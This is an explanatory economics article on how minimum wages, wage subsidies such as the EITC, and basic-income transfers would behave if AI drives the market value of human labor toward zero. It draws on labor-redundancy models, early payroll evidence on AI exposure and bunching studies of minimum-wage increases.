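# Minimum wages, wage subsidies and cash transfers if AI drives the market value of work toward zero

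## How do wage floors, wage subsidies and cash transfers work?

A minimum wage is the least an employer may legally pay for an hour of work. A wage subsidy is public money that a worker or an employer receives only if the worker has a job. A cash transfer is paid directly to a person or household, and in some versions it does not depend on work. Governments use all three to raise the incomes of people who earn little, and economists have argued over them for more than a century. New Zealand enacted the first modern minimum wage in 1894 (Dube and Lindner, 2024, *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*). The United States adopted a federal minimum wage of 25 cents an hour in 1938 and a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975.

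These policies developed in economies where employers wanted a lot of human labor, including from people with few qualifications. If advanced AI comes to do much of what people are now paid to do, employers may offer far less for an hour of human work, and a wage floor or subsidy that works tolerably today could have quite different effects. Those effects depend on what determines wages.

### What decides a wage

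If an extra hour of a worker's time adds $20 to her employer's revenue, then $20 is the value of that hour's work. Economists call this the marginal product of labor, measured in dollars. The employer won't pay her more than that, because at $21 an hour it would lose a dollar on every hour she worked.

Her reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay at which she would choose to work, is $8. Income from other sources, such as a partner's earnings or a monthly government payment, would raise it. Any wage between $8 and $20, including the $14 she earns, is better for both her and her employer than no job.

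Where a wage lands in that range depends mostly on how hard employers compete. Under perfect competition, rival firms that could also get $20 from an hour of her work would outbid each other until her wage reached $20. In practice, wages usually stop short of that. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reviews research on the gap between wages and the value of work, and most estimates put it between 15% and 50% of the wage. For the worker in the example, the gap is $6 on a wage of $14, or 43%. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) finds a wider gap in American manufacturing, where the average plant pays workers 65 cents of each extra dollar they bring in, while the worker in the example gets 70 cents.

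Employers can hold pay down because a firm that pays a little less does not lose all its workers. There may be few other employers nearby in the same trade, and finding another job takes time. Workers also care about the commute, the hours and the people, and some will accept less money for a job that suits them. Economists call this wage-setting power "monopsony".

It also explains why the employer in the example doesn't hire more people, even though another hour of work brings in $20 and costs $14. Suppose the firm employs ten such workers, pays everyone the same wage, and has to offer $14.60 to attract an eleventh. The new hire would cost $14.60 plus a 60-cent raise for each of the other ten, or $20.60 an hour in all, for work worth $20, so the firm stays at ten. Here a 10% larger staff requires a 4.3% higher wage, which means that the number of willing workers responds to the firm's pay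 with an elasticity of about 2.3. Azar and Marinescu report that most estimates lie between 2 and 6. In the simplest models, the gap between the value of work and the wage, as a share of the wage, is one divided by this elasticity, so the less readily workers move, the wider the gap.

### Wage floors and how to measure them

If the government sets a wage floor (a legal minimum hourly wage) of $15, the worker's pay rises by a dollar, the employer still clears $5 an hour before training, payroll taxes and other costs, and the job continues. The floor may even add jobs. Because the firm has to pay all its staff $15 anyway, an eleventh worker adds $15 to its hourly wage bill rather than $20.60, and she still brings in $20. Azar and Marinescu conclude that a floor can raise employment as long as it stays below the wage that full competition would produce, which is $20 here. Where employers already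 compete that hard, any floor that raises pay also eliminates jobs.

How high a wage floor is depends on what people earn. A floor of $15 is high where most people earn $18 and low where most earn $40. Economists therefore divide the floor by the median wage, the middle wage in the distribution. This floor-to-median ratio is also called the Kaitz index. In 2024 it was 62.5% in France and 61.1% in the United Kingdom, according to Luebker and Schulten (2026), *WSI Minimum Wage Report 2026*. A European Union directive mentions 60% as a benchmark. For the US federal floor of $7.25, the ratio was 25.0%. That floor still applies in 20 states, according to *Myths vs. facts about the minimum wage* by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a higher federal floor. Many other states have gone to $15 or more. The institute puts two-thirds of the US median at roughly $17.70, which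 makes the $15 floor in the example about 56% of the median.

Economists compare the effects of different wage floors on jobs using the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1% by which the floor raises the group's wage. Dube and Zipperer (2024) use invented cases in *Own-Wage Elasticity* to show why this is better than counting jobs lost per increase in the floor. For each 1% rise in the floor, employment falls 0.10% in restaurants and 0.02% in retail. The restaurant loss is five times as large, but the floor also raises average pay five times as much in restaurants, because more people there earn the minimum. Dividing the job change by the pay change gives an elasticity of −0.2 in both cases.

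Across 72 studies in academic journals, Dube and Zipperer found a median own-wage elasticity of employment of −0.13. At that rate, a floor that raises a group's average pay by 10% eliminates 1.3% of its jobs, and the group keeps about 87% of the extra earnings it would have had without job losses. They call an effect small if it is closer to zero than −0.4 and large if it is beyond −0.8. Beyond −1, the group's total earnings fall. For a hundred workers like the one in the example, going from $14 to $15 is a 7% raise, and at the median estimate about one of them would lose their job.

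In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity must be negative. Dube and Lindner give the standard formula, −(1 − s)σ − sη, where s is labor's share of production, σ measures how easily firms swap workers for equipment, and η measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. If s is 30%, roughly the share of labor in restaurants' operating costs, and we set σ to 0.5 and η to 1 for illustration, the elasticity is −0.65, with −0.35 from replacing workers and −0.30 from lost sales. Both parts are negative whatever the numbers. The many estimates close to zero are one reason economists now take employers' wage-setting power seriously.

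### Payments that require a job

Employers bear the cost of a wage floor, at least at first, and taxpayers bear the cost of a wage subsidy. Wage subsidies, tax credits for workers and guaranteed public jobs are employment-linked transfers, meaning people without a job get nothing from them.

The largest American wage subsidy is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a yearly payment to low earners through the income tax. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (2026) gives the current schedule. For an unmarried parent of one child, the credit grows by 34 cents with each dollar of earnings until it reaches $4,427, at earnings of $13,020. It stays at that amount until earnings reach $23,890, then shrinks by about 16 cents per extra dollar and ends at earnings of $51,593. The worker in the example works 2,080 hours a year at $14 an hour and earns $29,120. If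 she is single with one child, she gets about $3,590, or $1.73 for each hour worked. If she is single with no children, she gets nothing, because the credit for single workers without children, which is at most $664, ends at earnings of $19,540.

Other subsidies go to employers. A hiring credit cuts the tax bill of a firm that hires someone from a group with poor job prospects. Under the US version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit*, a firm could claim 40% of the first-year wages of, for example, a food-stamp recipient or a person recently released from prison. In most cases only the first $6,000 counted, so the credit was at most $2,400, or about $1.15 an hour over a full-time year. Federal authorization expired on December 31, 2025, though the California Employment Development Department's *WOTC Program Update* tells employers to keep applying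 in case Congress renews it. A payroll tax cut applies more broadly, lowering the tax that employers owe on top of wages. If the tax is 10%, an hour of work at a $14 wage costs the firm $15.40, and abolishing the tax cuts the cost to $14.

Glasner and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, propose a subsidy that tops pay up toward a target wage, an idea they trace to the economist Edmund Phelps. The government would pay 80% of the difference between a worker's hourly wage and a target of $16. Someone earning $14 would get another $1.60, and someone earning $8 would get another $6.40, for a total of $14.40. The subsidy doesn't cover the full difference because everyone paid less than $16 would then end up with $16. Workers would gain nothing from a raise that left their pay below the target, and employers would have little reason to offer one.

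They also require the employer to pay at least $7.25 an hour from its own funds. Without that rule, a firm could put someone in a fake job at no pay and take a cut of the $12.80 an hour that the government would send. At a wage of $7.25, the subsidy is $7, which is less than the firm pays, so the fraud is unprofitable. But the rule excludes any job worth less than $7.25 an hour. Glasner and Ozimek suggest widening the range of wages that qualify if AI pushes many people into worse-paid jobs. Extending that range below $7.25 would bring the fake-job problem back.

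Who benefits from any of these subsidies, which economists call their incidence, depends on any resulting change in wages as well as on who receives the check.

### Payments that do not

People receive an unconditional transfer whether or not they work. The best-known form is a basic income, the same regular payment to everyone. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people with low incomes, working or not, and reduces the payment as income rises.

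A negative income tax and a basic income can leave a person with the same income. Suppose a negative income tax pays $12,000 a year to a person with no income, and the payment shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and ends up with $17,000. With a basic income of $12,000 and a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings, the same person receives $12,000, pays $5,000 in tax and also ends up with $17,000. Kasy (2018), in *Why a Universal Basic Income Is Better Than Subsidies of Low-Wage Work*, similarly describes basic income as support for everybody at the bottom that taxes gradually take back as earnings grow.

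An unconditional payment differs most from the EITC at zero earnings, where the payment is largest and the EITC is zero. The EITC pays a single parent 34 cents for each dollar of the first $13,020 earned, while the negative income tax described above reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Because the worker in the example receives an unconditional payment whether or not she takes the job, it raises her reservation wage, perhaps from $8 to $10. Kasy considers this an advantage because a person with an income to fall back on can refuse a bad offer.

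### What happens to the example when the value of work falls

In the example so far, the worker's hour was worth $20, her pay was $14, her reservation wage was $8, and a $15 floor raised her pay without ending the job. Suppose AI systems learn to do part of the same work cheaply, and her hour now adds only $12 to revenue. This is a partial fall, because the value of her hour is still above her reservation wage. In a deep fall, it drops below her reservation wage, to $4. In the near-zero case, it drops to 50 cents. The floor stays at $15 in all three cases.

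| Case | Value of an hour's work | Employer's gain or loss per hour at $15 | Does the job survive the floor? | Hourly subsidy that would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $20.00 | +$5.00 | Yes | None |
| Partial fall | $12.00 | −$3.00 | No | $3.00 |
| Deep fall | $4.00 | −$11.00 | No | $11.00 |
| Near-zero case | $0.50 | −$14.50 | No | $14.50 |

To save the job, the subsidy has to cover the whole gap between the wage floor and the value of an hour's work, which is 20% of the wage in the partial fall, 73% in the deep fall and 97% in the near-zero case. It also has to reduce what the employer spends. A credit paid to the worker would not save the job, because the firm would still have to pay her $15 for an hour of work worth less than that.

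Nearly all the evidence on wage floors comes from conditions like those of the $20 hour. The 97 studies in Dube and Zipperer's *Minimum Wage Own-Wage Elasticity Repository* (2025) all measure the effects of changes in a legal minimum, and most of those minimums were below or close to the value of the work. AI could push the value of work below an unchanged floor. Azar and Marinescu point out that a floor's effect on jobs depends on its level relative to that value, so a small job loss measured at $15 for work worth $20 may not carry over to $15 for work worth $12. Subsidies raise a similar problem, since the American credits described above come to a dollar or two an hour and the deep fall calls for $11. We therefore need to know why job losses from wage floors have mostly been small, and whether the same reasons would still apply with the floor above the value of the work.

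## Could AI push the market value of work toward zero?

The worker in the example became less valuable to her employer because AI could do her work more cheaply. The cost of a machine that does the same job caps the wage for that job. If an AI system can produce everything she produces in an hour for $12, neither her employer nor any other firm that can rent the system has a reason to pay her $13. Customers want the work as much as they did when her hour was worth $20, but her hour now saves a firm only $12.

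Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that this ceiling falls as machines improve. They consider a case where the cost of replacing a person halves every two years, roughly the long-run trend in computing. At that pace, the $12 ceiling would fall to the worker's reservation wage of $8 after 14 months, to $4 after a little over three years and to 50 cents after about nine.

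A low wage ceiling in one job does a worker limited harm if she can take another. For centuries people have moved from work that machines took over to work they couldn't do. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5% of American jobs in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. The value of work in general can approach zero only if people can no longer move to work that machines can't do.

### What it would take for labor to be redundant

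Korinek and Juelfs distinguish what machines can do from what they cost. They call machines perfect substitutes for labor if enough extra machines could replace any amount of human work without reducing output. That alone need not lower anyone's pay, since a robot that cleans offices for $1,000 an hour would cost far more than a human cleaner.

Labor is redundant in the strong sense if the replacement machines also cost less than keeping the worker alive. Let F(ℓ, m) be what the economy produces with ℓ hours of labor and m dollars' worth of machines, and let c₀ be the cost of subsistence per hour worked. Strong redundancy holds if, for every ℓ and m, some amount of extra machines Δm satisfies both F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m) and Δm < c₀ℓ. If a person needs $24 a day to live and works eight hours a day, c₀ is $3. Strong redundancy would then require machines to do every kind of paid work for less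 than $3 per hour of labor replaced.

The weak version of redundancy only requires that an extra hour of labor add less than c₀ to output, so it can hold even if some jobs still need people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which someone has to press the on-switch of the machines every morning. Labor is essential there, but the job takes very few people, and if one of them demands high pay, the owner can hire someone else who wants the work. The wage therefore settles at what one more worker would add, which is less than it costs to live.

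Weak redundancy depends on how many people are looking for work. If income support allowed enough of them to stop, workers would become scarcer and their pay could rise back above subsistence. Under strong redundancy, pay would not recover in this way, because firms could still use the machine for less than $3 an hour.

Subsistence is also different from the reservation wage, which in the example is $8. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a person whose other income does not cover subsistence has a reservation wage of zero, because she has to take whatever work there is. The worker in the example can refuse to work for less than $8 only because she has something else to live on. Without it, she would work for $4 or less if the value of her hour fell to $4 and the law allowed it.

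### How wages could collapse while some work remains

The on-switch example has a counterpart in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which models the whole economy as it approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. The paper ranks the tasks that make up human work by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task in the ranking, but machines can do only those below a frontier that moves up over time.

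At first, automation raises wages. Machines do some tasks cheaply, output grows, and demand rises for the tasks that only people can do. As automation continues, the available capital spreads over more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Eventually the remaining human tasks cannot employ everyone at the old wage. Some people go back to work that machines also do, for no more than the machines would cost, and competition lowers everyone else's pay to the same level.

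The point at which wages fall to the return on capital depends on how much capital there is per worker. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital and a unit of labor do the same amount of work in an automated task. With equal amounts of each, wages fall that far once machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labor, once they can do about 91%. In their illustration of the capital-rich economy, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%, mostly in the last few percentage points before the threshold.

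Over time, automation races against investment, because new capital makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow about 2% a year, indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
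| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

If there are always harder tasks left to automate, wages collapse only when the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year exceeds (A − ρ − δ)/η, the rate at which a fully automated economy would grow. A is that economy's productivity, ρ is how impatient savers are, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how strongly savers dislike uneven consumption. With Korinek and Suh's values, the limit is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. Up to 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth.

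Fixed supplies of resources such as land and minerals worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource, with a 10% share of income, to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Each new machine has less land and fewer minerals to work with, so investment slows and no longer keeps labor scarce.

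Their starting values imply that the collapse would cut the competitive wage by about 64%. For the worker's job, it would fall from $20 an hour to about $7, just under her reservation wage. But the size of the drop depends mostly on how much capital they assume it takes to replace one person.

### How wages could hold up under full automation

Standard economics doesn't imply, without further assumptions, that wages must fall once machines can do everything. Robots that do the work of people are in effect extra population, and if a country's population doubles along with its land, buildings and tools, wages need not fall. They fall if something workers and robots both need, such as land, doesn't grow along with their numbers.

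*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this logic. In the model's long run, the economy can do all work with computing power ("compute"), and a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace her. If replacing an hour of her work takes compute that could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods, her hour is worth $20. This caps her wage, but compute does not become worthless as it grows plentiful, because each additional unit still produces goods.

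A falling ceiling on wages therefore need not reduce what wages buy. If every kind of work came to need half as much compute, the ceiling would halve when measured in compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as many goods, so wages would buy as much as before. A worker loses when the compute needed to do her job falls faster than the compute needed to produce the goods she buys. For the real value of her hour to fall to 50 cents, AI would have to become far better at her job than at growing food or building houses.

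Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI. If AI pushed them down, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce for one another by the old methods and earn what they used to. In a competitive economy no group can gain by splitting off like this, so wages in the economy with AI must be at least as high as before.

The argument holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. Suppose workers in the zone produce $23 worth of goods an hour and spend $3 on energy, land and tools, which leaves $20. If AI companies outside bid up the price of those inputs fivefold, the workers pay $15 and have $8 left. Restrepo thinks the scope for such losses is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and other inputs. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still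 rise, but a worker who owns no land could end up with less.

Total wages can also hold up while many people's wages fall. Restrepo finds that wages move in jumps when compute is plentiful and progress in AI methods limits the pace of automation. When AI becomes able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn large premiums in the meantime. When compute is the limit instead, wages adjust gradually.

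The models disagree much more about wages than about labor's share of income, the part of all income that goes to workers. In Restrepo's model, labor's share falls to zero as compute grows, but wages do not. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, shows that wages and labor's share have separate tipping points. Both tipping points depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to use 2% more AI per worker.

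In Yango's model, more AI lowers labor's share of income whenever this elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above about 3.03, which is 1 divided by physical capital's 33% share of income. At an elasticity of 2, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and cuts labor's share by about 1%. By the same formula, 10% more AI lowers the wage by 0.27% at an elasticity of 5.

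Yango considers elasticities above 3.03 implausible because they lie well outside existing estimates. But those estimates describe technologies that firms have already used, and an AI system that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for the worker than most software has been. Korinek and Suh's collapse happens when capital and labor become perfect substitutes, which in Yango's terms is an infinite elasticity.

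### Comparative advantage, physical work and the human touch

Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. A country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade if it specializes in what it is least bad at. On this view, people will always have some work to sell, even if machines do everything better. Korinek and Juelfs answer that trade theory takes each country's workers as given, whether or not they earn enough to live on. Someone whose work is worth 50 cents an hour may still have a comparative advantage in it but cannot live on the pay.

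Restrepo explains why people would not keep a growing set of jobs to themselves, contrary to a simple reading of the principle. If only people did some essential kind of work, its amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back. Firms would therefore use compute for that work too, and its wage would settle at the cost of the compute needed to do it. Only work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance, might stay entirely human. Even there, pay could not rise above the cost of using AI, because firms would then switch to it.

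Physical work has protected many people so far, because robots lag behind software. If plumbers are scarce and AI makes everyone else more productive, this bottleneck raises plumbers' pay, but it helps them much less once displaced office workers train as plumbers. As in the on-switch economy, the effect depends on how much physical work there is compared with the number of people who can do it. In Korinek and Suh's model, a bottleneck in land or energy works against labor, so physical bottlenecks can support either side of the argument.

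Customers may also prefer a human being for some services. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. These jobs can keep wages up only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does better, and have the money to pay for the service. If most income went to a small number of owners, those owners would have to buy a huge amount of human services to keep everyone else in work.

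Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs would let wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. It is unclear how much people would pay for human company when a cheaper and more skilled alternative exists, and this objection probably depends most on the answer.

### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

Payroll records contain the clearest signs of an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work, not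 those where it mainly assists them.

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, which uses data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% employment gap between young people in jobs exposed to AI and their less exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Because the gap is relative, it can widen when less exposed jobs grow as well as when exposed jobs are cut.

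Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no damage to young graduates as a group in a different kind of data, the US government's monthly household survey. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had given up looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

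Both findings can be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as a loss in the payroll study and as employed in the household survey. The wider labor market was not weak. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September that the American recovery was regaining momentum.

The 2025 payroll study also found that employers had adjusted mainly through employment and much less through pay. This finding is in tension with an argument that came out of Google DeepMind in October 2026. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how people and AI systems group themselves into firms, and Imas concluded that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment.

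Their worked example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both skills but help a team work together. A firm's output depends heavily on its weaker skill, so mixed teams produce far more per person than coders or writers alone. Before AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators 2.41, in units where running one copy of an AI system costs 1. The example then adds an AI that matches the average person working alone, both in skill and in coordination. Human teams still outperform it, but firms can run as many copies as they like, and the extra output drives down the price of what everyone makes. All 14 people keep their jobs, but pay falls 30% for coders and writers, to 2.90, and 46% for coordinators, to 1.30.

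Pay falls much further if the AI becomes better than every human at both skills while its coordination stays the same. Coders and writers then earn 0.39 and coordinators earn 0.48. They still work because a person without a job gets only 0.25 in this version of the example.

When Imas and colleagues raise that outside income to 1, the harm shifts from pay to employment. Once AI coordination improves past a certain point, all-AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero at once. The prediction that wages will fall before jobs disappear therefore depends on pay being free to fall. A minimum wage prevents that for low-paid workers. If the value of the example worker's hour fell 30%, from $20 to $14, she would lose her job under a $15 minimum wage without first taking a pay cut.

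The payroll evidence could reflect a similar rigidity, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and find it easier to leave entry-level posts unfilled. The evidence could also mean that the model, in which wages adjust instantly, gets the order of changes wrong. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

### A fall in some occupations or in all of them

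The effects of wage floors and subsidies depend heavily on whether the value of work falls in some occupations or nearly everywhere. If the worker's hour falls to $4 in her own occupation but would be worth $17 in a job she could learn, the $15 floor doesn't keep her out of that job. She needs time, perhaps training, and something to live on while she moves. A subsidy of $11 an hour to preserve her old job would pay her to stay where her work is worth less. If her hour is worth $4 in every job, the floor rules out all the work she could get.

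The ratio of the minimum wage to the median wage also depends on how widely wages fall. A slump in a few occupations hardly changes the national median, so a $15 minimum stays at about 56% of it while becoming far too high for the workers affected. In a general slump, the ratio rises even if the law doesn't change. If the US median fell by 30%, a $15 minimum would be about 81% of it, and if the median fell by half, the minimum would be higher than the median.

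In an intermediate case modeled by Korinek and Suh, workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, and a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most people's labor loses its value. A fall in wages in one occupation can also spread to others, because workers who leave it compete for jobs there.

Data through mid-2026 suggest that young people in jobs exposed to AI are losing ground while most other workers are unaffected. This is weak evidence about the long run, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model keep rising until shortly before they collapse. A better warning sign would be falling real pay in jobs that AI still cannot do, as people displaced from other work crowd into them.

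## What does the bunching evidence show about minimum wages and jobs?

Jobs eliminated by a minimum wage are hard to see in total employment, because the minimum directly affects few workers. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, studied 138 increases in American state minimum wages. On average, 8.6% of workers had been earning less than the new minimum. If an increase had eliminated one in twenty of those workers' jobs, total employment would have fallen by about 0.4%, which normal fluctuations in a state's economy can easily hide. Cengiz and colleagues therefore counted only jobs paying near the minimum, a method known as the bunching estimator.

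### Counting jobs on either side of the floor

The bunching method sorts jobs into narrow bands of hourly pay, called wage bins. When a state raises its minimum wage from $13 to $15, jobs paying $13 and $14 disappear from their bins and are counted as missing jobs. Some of them may no longer exist, while others now pay $15 or slightly more and are counted as excess jobs in the bins at and just above the new minimum. If the excess jobs match the missing jobs, employers raised pay and kept the positions. If there are fewer excess jobs than missing ones, the difference is the number of low-wage jobs lost.

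Some jobs would have left the lower bins anyway, because pay tends to rise over time. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the same bins in states that did not raise their minimum wage, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows an invented example with two states that have a million jobs each. Counts are in thousands of jobs.

| Hourly wage | Raising state, before | Raising state, after | Comparison state, before | Comparison state, after | Effect of the floor |
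|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 30 | 2 | 30 | 25 | −23 |
| $14 | 50 | 8 | 50 | 45 | −37 |
| $15 | 60 | 115 | 60 | 62 | +53 |
| $16 | 60 | 69 | 60 | 63 | +6 |
| $17 or more | 800 | 805 | 800 | 805 | 0 |

The $14 bin, which includes the worker in the running example, lost 42,000 jobs in the state that raised its minimum wage. The same bin lost 5,000 in the comparison state, which didn't raise its minimum, so the increase accounts for 37,000. In total, 60,000 jobs are missing below $15 and 59,000 excess jobs appear at $15 and $16. Ten thousand jobs are still recorded below $15 because most states exempt some workers, such as those who get tips, and because people misreport their pay in surveys.

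The job effect is the net change, a loss of 1,000 jobs, divided by the 80,000 jobs that used to pay less than $15, or −1.25%. The wage effect is the percentage change in average pay for those jobs. The 80,000 workers earned $1,090,000 an hour in total, or $13.63 each. The missing jobs paid $817,000 an hour and the excess jobs pay $891,000, so the total rises to $1,164,000 for 79,000 workers, or $14.73 each, which is 8.1% more than before. The own-wage elasticity is −1.25 divided by 8.1, or −0.15, which is close to the median in Dube and Zipperer's collection.

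The calculation counts jobs and doesn't track individual workers. Even if the net loss is 1,000 jobs, more than 1,000 workers could have lost out to more experienced applicants.

### What happened after 138 increases

Cengiz and colleagues applied the method to wages reported from 1979 to 2016 in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They studied minimum wage increases of at least 25 cents that directly affected at least 2% of a state's workers. The average increase was 10.1% after inflation. They followed employment in each 25-cent bin from three years before an increase to five years after it. They assumed that an increase could affect jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to just under $5 above it. They left federal increases out of the main analysis because no state then had a lower minimum to serve as a comparison.

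| Effect over the five years after an increase | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing jobs below the new floor, as a share of all jobs | −1.8% | 0.4 |
| Excess jobs at or above the new floor, as a share of all jobs | +2.1% | 0.3 |
| Employment of affected workers | +2.8% | 2.9 |
| Average pay of affected workers | +6.8% | 1.0 |
| Own-wage elasticity | +0.41 | 0.43 |

The 2.8% rise in employment is within about two standard errors of zero, so it could be due to chance and is not evidence that floors create jobs. The results make large losses unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval excludes any elasticity below −0.45. The missing jobs amount to much less than the 8.6% of workers who earned less than the new floor, because some of those workers were exempt, some would have had raises anyway, and states often raised their floors several times in quick succession.

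The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. When Cengiz and colleagues varied how they controlled for local trends, the estimated effect on affected workers' employment ranged from −1.9% to +3.6%. The most negative version gave an elasticity of −0.449, with a standard error of 0.574. That version alone could not rule out an elasticity of −1.5, at which a minimum wage would reduce low-paid workers' total earnings.

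They also checked whether employers had replaced less-qualified workers with better-qualified ones. Among people without a high school degree, missing jobs came to 6.5% of the group's employment and excess jobs to 7.5%. For teenagers, the figures were 11.4% and 12.7%. The most precise estimate is for the tenth of people whose age, education and other traits made them most likely to earn the minimum. Their elasticity was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.66. So employers don't seem to have kept the number of jobs steady by replacing weaker applicants with stronger ones.

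If employers had raised everyone below the minimum exactly to it, affected workers' pay would have risen 4.1%. It actually rose 6.8%, so about 40% of the gain (standard error 12 percentage points) came from spillovers, the raises that employers gave to keep some workers above the minimum. Spillovers reached wages up to $3 above the minimum. They went to people who already had jobs a year earlier, whose pay rose 9.5%. New entrants' pay rose 1.9%, with no detectable spillovers. Cengiz and colleagues suspect that employers were preserving pay differences among existing staff.

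### Industries that compete with distant producers

Tradable industries, where firms compete with producers in other places, may be an exception to the average. Employment of affected workers fell by 11.1% in these industries (standard error 13.6 percentage points) and by 10.1% in manufacturing (14.5). The corresponding own-wage elasticities, −1.91 and −1.39, would be large on Dube and Zipperer's scale, but their standard errors are 3.92 and 2.96. In restaurants, employment fell by 0.1% (2.6).

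These estimates are so imprecise that they could be due to chance. Cengiz and colleagues take them more seriously because a study of Hungary found the same pattern and linked it to customers who leave more readily when prices rise. If that explanation is right, AI could expose more employers to this kind of competition. A local bookkeeping firm, for example, faces a distant rival once its clients can buy bookkeeping from an AI company.

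### How high the floors were

Cengiz and colleagues estimated the effect of each minimum wage increase separately and compared it with the ratio of the minimum wage to the median wage. The ratios ran from 37% to 59%, excluding the District of Columbia, where the estimates were too noisy. At higher ratios, there were more missing jobs, but the number of excess jobs was higher by almost as much. The slope of the net employment effect against the ratio was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.048, so higher minimum wages in this range did not reduce employment measurably more than lower ones.

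At the lower end of the 95% interval, moving from a ratio of 37% to one of 59% would eliminate nearly 2% of all jobs in a state, more than the average number of missing jobs. The data therefore show no visible decline, but they don't establish that the effect is flat.

*Just After Minimum Wage Hikes* (2025) uses a similar method to compare prefectures, Japan's main regional units, and gets a different result. It finds that the net effect on jobs was more negative where the minimum wage was higher relative to the median wage. It covers only the short run.

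The $15 minimum wage in the running example is about 56% of the US median wage, which is near the top of the American range. If the median wage fell by 30%, the same minimum would be 81% of the median, and very little of this evidence applies to a ratio that high.

### Why economists summarize the same studies differently

Dube and Zipperer collected estimates from 88 studies, and those published since 2010 tend to be closer to zero than the overall median elasticity of −0.13. They included only studies in which the minimum wage clearly raised pay, because dividing by a pay effect near zero gives meaningless elasticities. In a 2022 survey of American studies published since the early 1990s, Neumark and Shirley instead stressed that most estimates of the employment effect are negative, especially for teenagers and less-skilled workers. A 2022 slide deck from the Hoover Institution quotes conflicting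 summaries by prominent economists and says that they "can't even agree on what we disagree about".

Much of this disagreement is about whether to focus on how many estimates are negative or on how large they are. A median of −0.13 already implies that more than half the estimates are negative. Neumark and Shirley's count is a good argument against the claim that minimum wages never reduce employment, but we can learn little from it about how many jobs are lost.

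The disagreement about methods is more serious. Many older studies ran a regression on all states and years together, allowing for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes each year. Cengiz and colleagues ran this kind of regression separately for each wage bin. A 10% higher minimum wage went with 1.4% lower total employment, but nearly all of the decline was in jobs paying more than $15 an hour, when the minimum wages studied were around $8 or $9. A $9 minimum is unlikely to eliminate jobs mostly at or above the median wage while sparing those that pay $10.

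Cengiz and colleagues traced the result to the 1980s expansion and the recession of 1990–91. States that raised their minimum wages in the 2000s happened to have done worse in those earlier years, and the difference showed up in the regression as an effect of the minimum wage. When they used only data from 1993 onward, which covers 86% of the increases they studied, the older method also showed small effects.

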